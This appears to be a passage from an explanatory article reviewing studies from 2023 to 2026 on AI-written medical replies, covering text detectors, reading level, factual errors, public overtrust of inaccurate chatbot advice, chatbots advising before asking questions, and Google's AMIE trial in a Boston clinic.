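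Gemini's style also depended on what the patient feared. Given the same medical facts, it expressed empathy in 43% of replies to patients who feared treatment and 85% of replies to those who feared going without it. A detector trained on replies to one group could therefore misjudge Gemini's replies to the other.

Reading level varies in the same way. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, compared GPT-5's answers with human ones on 50 questions from iCliniq and 50 from MedQuAD, a collection based on US National Institutes of Health websites. The human answers in MedQuAD are expert-written web pages rather than replies to individual patients. These are the average reading grades:

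| Author | MedQuAD | iCliniq |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians or other experts | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5, default prompt | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5, prompt asking for empathy | 10.0 | 13.1 |

With the default prompt, GPT-5 wrote at a reading level about five grades above the human authors. When the prompt asked for empathy, its prose became much simpler, and on the MedQuAD questions it was easier to read than the experts' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote harder prose than the human authors by default and simpler prose when the prompt asked for empathy. Two older models, Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2, didn't differ significantly from the human authors in reading level with the default prompt. A detector that treated difficult prose as a sign of AI might catch GPT-5 with the default prompt but miss it when the prompt asked for empathy.

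These differences also appear in Chinese. In *Evaluation of large language models in generating and optimizing educational materials*, six models wrote Chinese information for families about giving newborns oxygen at home. The models differed significantly on all nine measures of language, including vocabulary variety and sentence complexity.

### Detectors in 2026

Newer detectors are sometimes still tested on old medical answers. *DeBERTa-ConPara* uses HC3, and *Detecting the Machine* (2026) also uses it, including HC3's medical questions. ChatGPT wrote the HC3 answers within about two months of its release. *Detecting the Machine* also tests its detectors on text from five open models that they hadn't been trained on, such as Llama 3.1 8B, but these models are far smaller than the ones behind today's leading chatbots.

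A better test for hospitals would use replies to patients from several current models, and would leave one model and one hospital out of the detector's training. Leaving out a hospital would check that the detector hadn't just learned how a particular group of clinicians writes. The test would also need to report how many clinicians' replies the detector wrongly flags, separately for short and long messages. None of the detector studies described here did all of this.

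General-purpose models may remove the need to retrain a detector for each new chatbot. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), published in November, tests whether models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol can tell if a person or an AI wrote a text. Because the models might remember human texts from their training data, the researchers also tried 200 stories that people had published or models had written after the two models' training ended. The models did about as well on these as on the older fiction. However, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had written half of the 200 stories themselves, so the test can't show how well they would recognise text from a model released later. The study covers news and fiction, which usually give a reader much more text to judge than a short reply from a clinic.

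## When a well-written reply is wrong: what style shows about the limits of AI advice

Knowing who wrote a reply doesn't show whether its advice is right. Patients usually can't check the medical content themselves, so they may judge a reply by its writing, such as how clear, thorough and confident it sounds. A few studies show how reliable those cues are, because experts also judged whether the replies were correct.

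### A drug information centre in Hannover

In the Hannover study by Krichevsky and colleagues, the three doctors who almost always recognised ChatGPT's replies also judged the advice. They had 1, 4 and 23 years of experience. The 70 questions, from June to October 2023, came mostly from physicians who had asked the medical school's drug information centre for help. Physicians and pharmacists at the centre draft each answer, and a senior physician approves it. The quality scores are medians out of 5, written as centre/ChatGPT.

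| | 1 year | 4 years | 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 |
| Quality of language | 5 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 3 |
| Replies with a factual error | 5.7% / 45.7% | 7.1% / 32.9% | 17.1% / 55.7% |
| Preferred the centre's reply | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |

The doctor with four years of experience gave both sets of replies the top median score for language but found factual errors in about a third of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's replies were also much longer than the centre's, so neither good writing nor length was a sign of good pharmacology here.

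One of the worst errors concerned tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic to stop bacteria from breaking the antibiotic down. ChatGPT described tazobactam as a sedative and suggested it might interact with hydromorphone, a strong opioid painkiller. The warning would have been sensible if tazobactam were a sedative, because sedatives and opioids are dangerous together. A reader who didn't know the drug would have had no reason to doubt the warning, and might have withheld a useful treatment. In another reply, ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

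The centre's own worst errors were mostly omissions, such as not mentioning that aspirin and the anticoagulant tinzaparin together raise the risk of bleeding. Omissions can also harm patients and are at least as hard to notice from the text.

The error rates are rough estimates. The three doctors often disagreed about which replies contained errors (their agreement was 0.49, where 1 is perfect). They also knew which replies were ChatGPT's, so they may have searched those harder. But all three found several times as many errors in ChatGPT's replies, and at least one, calling insulin a painkiller, was a clear factual error.

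### Why the forum study found the opposite

In the forum study by Ayers and colleagues, clinicians usually preferred ChatGPT's reply. Both studies used GPT-3.5, so the model's age can't explain why their results differ. But its age is the main reason not to apply the Hannover error rates to current chatbots.

The Hannover questions were much harder. All but two of the 70 concerned a particular patient, and more than half involved the combined effects of drugs. The questions were also in German, and GPT-3.5 had been trained mostly on English text. The human competition was much stronger too. The forum's doctors were volunteers, whereas Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that the centre's staff typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on a reply.

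Another difference is that the Hannover raters had to say whether they had found any factual errors, which the forum raters did not do separately.

### How the public rates inaccurate replies

The Hannover doctors could judge the advice separately from how well it was written because they knew the subject. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested people without that knowledge. Their 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, describes the experiments in detail.

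The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a site where physicians answer the public. They had GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's first model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI reply was accurate, and the researchers used these judgments to class 56% of the AI replies as high accuracy and 44% as low.

The people who failed to tell the doctors' replies from the AI's felt about as confident when wrong as when right. In another experiment, 96 people rated replies without knowing who wrote them. The scores run from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

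| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the reply valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek further medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI replies about as highly as the doctors' replies and said they were about as likely to act on them. They did rate the accurate AI replies slightly higher than the inaccurate ones, but their judgement was of little practical use. Suppose someone reads one of the 150 AI replies at random. Before the reader says anything, the chance that it is a high-accuracy reply is 56%. If the reader calls it valid, the chance becomes:

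(0.56 × 0.95) / (0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.87) = 0.58

The reader's approval raises the chance by only two percentage points.

Clarity may explain why the low-accuracy AI replies did so well. Readers said they understood them better than the doctors' replies (4.48 against 3.97), some of which were hard to read. One, about taping fingers for American football, is full of typing errors and has an unclosed bracket. Length can't explain the result, because the low-accuracy AI replies were shorter, averaging 40 words against the doctors' 47.

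The paper's title somewhat overstates the evidence. A reply counted as low accuracy even if three physicians answered "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so some weren't clearly wrong. The researchers also didn't sort the doctors' replies by accuracy. When six other physicians rated both kinds of reply without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Readers who trusted the two about equally may therefore have been less mistaken than the title suggests. They were also imagining themselves as the patient, and people with a real illness might be more careful.

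One of the printed examples shows how a cautious reply can mislead. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered "No" and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Judged by its hedges, GPT-3 would seem more careful than the doctor, but its reply left the patient considering the wrong operation.

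### What current models know

A reply can be bad because its author doesn't know the medicine, doesn't know enough about the patient, or won't see what happens next. ChatGPT's mistake about tazobactam clearly came from a lack of medical knowledge, which is where models have improved most since 2023.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares physicians with Doctorina, a specialised clinical AI system, and with general AI models on about 150 primary care cases. The scores, on an exploratory scale from 0 to 100, cover the tests and examinations each would order and the initial treatment.

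| | Tests and examinations | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 |

All five systems scored higher than the physicians on both measures, although Gemini's lead on treatment was tiny. This is strong evidence against the idea that chatbots write well but know little. The physicians and all five systems scored lower on treatment than on tests, so the drop isn't unique to AI.

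Rarer diseases are harder for language models. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models worked through 20 complex blood cancer cases and could request further information one item at a time. They averaged 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for weighing the alternative diagnoses. So a model may name the right disease and still give a poor account of the alternatives, which matters in cases where its first answer is wrong. Newer models did better, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall.

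The AI tools that the public uses still make many mistakes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Among the summaries that researchers could check for specific errors, 13.0% of those for questions about emergency referrals had inaccurate or harmful content, as did 27.5% of those for questions where the evidence or the case was uncertain. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that a fifth of the answers in a test of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, were "highly problematic".

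These results are compatible with the high scores in primary care. The best models have far more knowledge than GPT-3.5 had, but a quick summary above a list of search results may come from a weaker model or use only part of its knowledge. Nobody in these studies put the Hannover questions to a current model, which would be the most direct test of how much has changed.

### Answering before asking

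Even a model with accurate medical knowledge can give bad advice if it lacks an important fact about the patient. Seegmiller and colleagues examined drafts of portal replies and found that they hardly ever contained questions about symptoms, but the drafts came from small models.

Larger chatbots had the same habit in 2025. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was the standard model, and the researchers had trained the other to ask for missing details. In the conversations that people shared, this is what the first reply contained:

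| | Standard model | Model trained to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 8.0% | 87.7% |
| Only open-ended questions, or none | about 92% | about 12% |

People rated the model that asked questions as more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they were neutral about which one they would use next time. The two versions had different screen layouts, which may have affected the ratings. The researchers measured satisfaction rather than whether the advice was right.

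In an earlier round of the same research, the chatbot put its questions inside long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". A long, thorough reply can therefore make people less likely to provide the information needed to advise them.

A small test from August 2026 suggests that chatbots now ask more questions but often don't wait for the answers. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), researchers gave four invented cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude. Eight of the 12 first replies asked at least three questions relevant to how urgent the problem was, but nine of the 12 also gave advice on managing the problem at home before the patient had answered. When the researchers told the models to ask first, all 12 replies asked such questions and none gave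 early advice.

A model can ask many questions and still miss relevant facts. In *ELICITED* (2026), models gathered only 58% to 68% of the relevant facts after ten rounds of questions. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports that diagnoses barely improved after a short interview, because the models kept asking questions that revealed little. The models also did markedly worse when the simulated patient had less education or spoke the language less fluently, even with the same medical facts. Those patients probably most need a doctor or chatbot that can draw out the facts.

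Models may also confirm things they can't verify. In one example from *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), a patient following a care procedure asked whether the product in front of them was Vaseline. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only the text of the question, but replied that it appeared to be. A medical expert with the same text left such points open and helped patients check for themselves. All seven models tested made fewer errors when given more medical background, but errors remained.

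So models have improved less on this limit than on their lack of knowledge. It seems to depend largely on training and instructions, since both changed the models' behaviour so much.

### When the public uses a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how much missing information matters in practice. It reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a scenario written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They had to decide what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

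People using the chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than the control group did, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Yet the models did very well at naming conditions when they worked without the participants. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage. The middle figure is an average of the three models.

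| Stage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in the conversation | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The drop between the first two stages was about 26 percentage points, probably in large part because people left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that lacked important details, and the participant supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

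An even larger share disappeared after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and participants weren't very good at choosing among them. Asking better questions would help the chatbot get the missing details, but it would also need to make clear which condition mattered most and why.

The models were also sometimes inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known from a single reply that slightly different wording might have produced the opposite advice.

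Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now old. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice. But even then, the models' lack of knowledge wasn't the main reason participants failed to name relevant conditions, so more knowledge alone may not help much. Researchers also can't safely replace human participants with simulated ones, because language models playing the patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did.

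### Google's chatbot in a Boston clinic

The best evidence that a chatbot can do better with real patients comes from AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, The Lancet, October 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. The analysis covers 98 patients who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment.

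Unlike a chatbot that answers at once, AMIE keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing facts, and uses them to choose its next question. Before it suggests anything, it summarises the information it has gathered and invites the patient to correct it. The patient's doctor then receives the transcript.

AMIE's first suggestion matched the eventual diagnosis in 56% of cases. That diagnosis was among its top three suggestions in 75% of cases and in its full list of up to seven in 90%. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the eventual diagnosis, so AMIE's suggestions were sometimes compared with a clinician's best judgement.

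Brodeur and colleagues also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own clinicians. To remove differences in style, they cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and used Gemini to rewrite both sets of plans in a common format. The physicians who then rated them guessed the source correctly 59% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 69%), which may be no better than chance. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective.

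The comparison was unequal, mostly in the clinicians' favor. They could examine the patient, and most of those who returned a survey had read AMIE's transcript, including its suggested diagnoses. AMIE had only the chat, so it is impressive that it came so close.

The safety results are also good, with some qualifications. A physician supervised every chat and never had to stop one. However, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. In one chat, AMIE mistook a past operation for a future one. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that a doctor later rated another chat "somewhat harmful" because a possible cancer diagnosis had made the patient anxious. Clinicians who had read the transcript said it helped them prepare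 for 33 of 44 visits.

The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe the chatbot would be without such close supervision.

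### Who follows up

Parsons (2026), in *Dr. ChatGPT is Getting Remarkably Good at Diagnosing Health Problems*, argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. Parsons accepts that AI sometimes diagnoses better than doctors, and cites an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 correctly diagnosed 78% of complex cases. But the choice of treatment also depends on what the patient has been through and which risks they will accept.

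The evidence for this division is mixed. AMIE's less practical plans support it, and the models' lower score for treating blood cancer supports it weakly. The primary care comparison is evidence against it, since every system scored at least as well as the physicians on initial treatment. Those scores may not reflect what a particular patient wants, but a chatbot could ask about that too.

A stronger argument, made in News Arena's *‘Dr ChatGPT’ wins on diagnosis, loses to real doctors on care* (2026), a version of the same article, is that a good doctor can return to an uncertain question as the patient's circumstances change. A doctor who writes "this is probably viral" can see the patient again a few days later and change the diagnosis. In an ordinary chatbot conversation, nobody finds out whether the patient got better unless the patient comes back and says so.

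A reader can't tell from a reply whether anyone will follow up. One of the GPT-4 drafts at UC San Diego included a promise to check the patient's records for any tests due. A model can write that as easily as a doctor can, but it only helps the patient if a person or a system then checks the records. More medical knowledge wouldn't solve this problem, but a clinic could solve much of it by connecting a chatbot to its records and appointments and making a named clinician responsible, which is roughly how AMIE worked in Boston.

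### How much the writing reveals

Length, warmth and confidence are weak evidence of accuracy, whoever wrote the reply. The Hannover centre's short replies were much better than ChatGPT's long ones. A doctor may be curt only because they are busy, and a model can open with sympathy whether or not its advice is correct.

Style may be a slightly better guide to the quality of a doctor's reply than to that of a chatbot's. In the forum study, quality and empathy scores were more closely related for the physicians' replies than for ChatGPT's, which are polished by default. This conclusion is tentative, because a kind tone may itself have raised the quality scores.

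Readers are probably most tempted to judge whether a reply is right by how confident it sounds. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". But the small Llama model in Ayadi's study sounded about as certain as the physicians, even though some of its claims contradicted theirs.

Patients can learn more by checking whether a reply fits their own case. They know which medicines they take, which illnesses they have had and what they left out of their message. In the August 2026 test, one of the invented patients was vomiting, and none of the three chatbots began by asking about long-term illness or medication. Even when told to ask first, only one did. A patient with diabetes could notice the missing question without knowing any pharmacology, and could mention the diabetes before following the advice.
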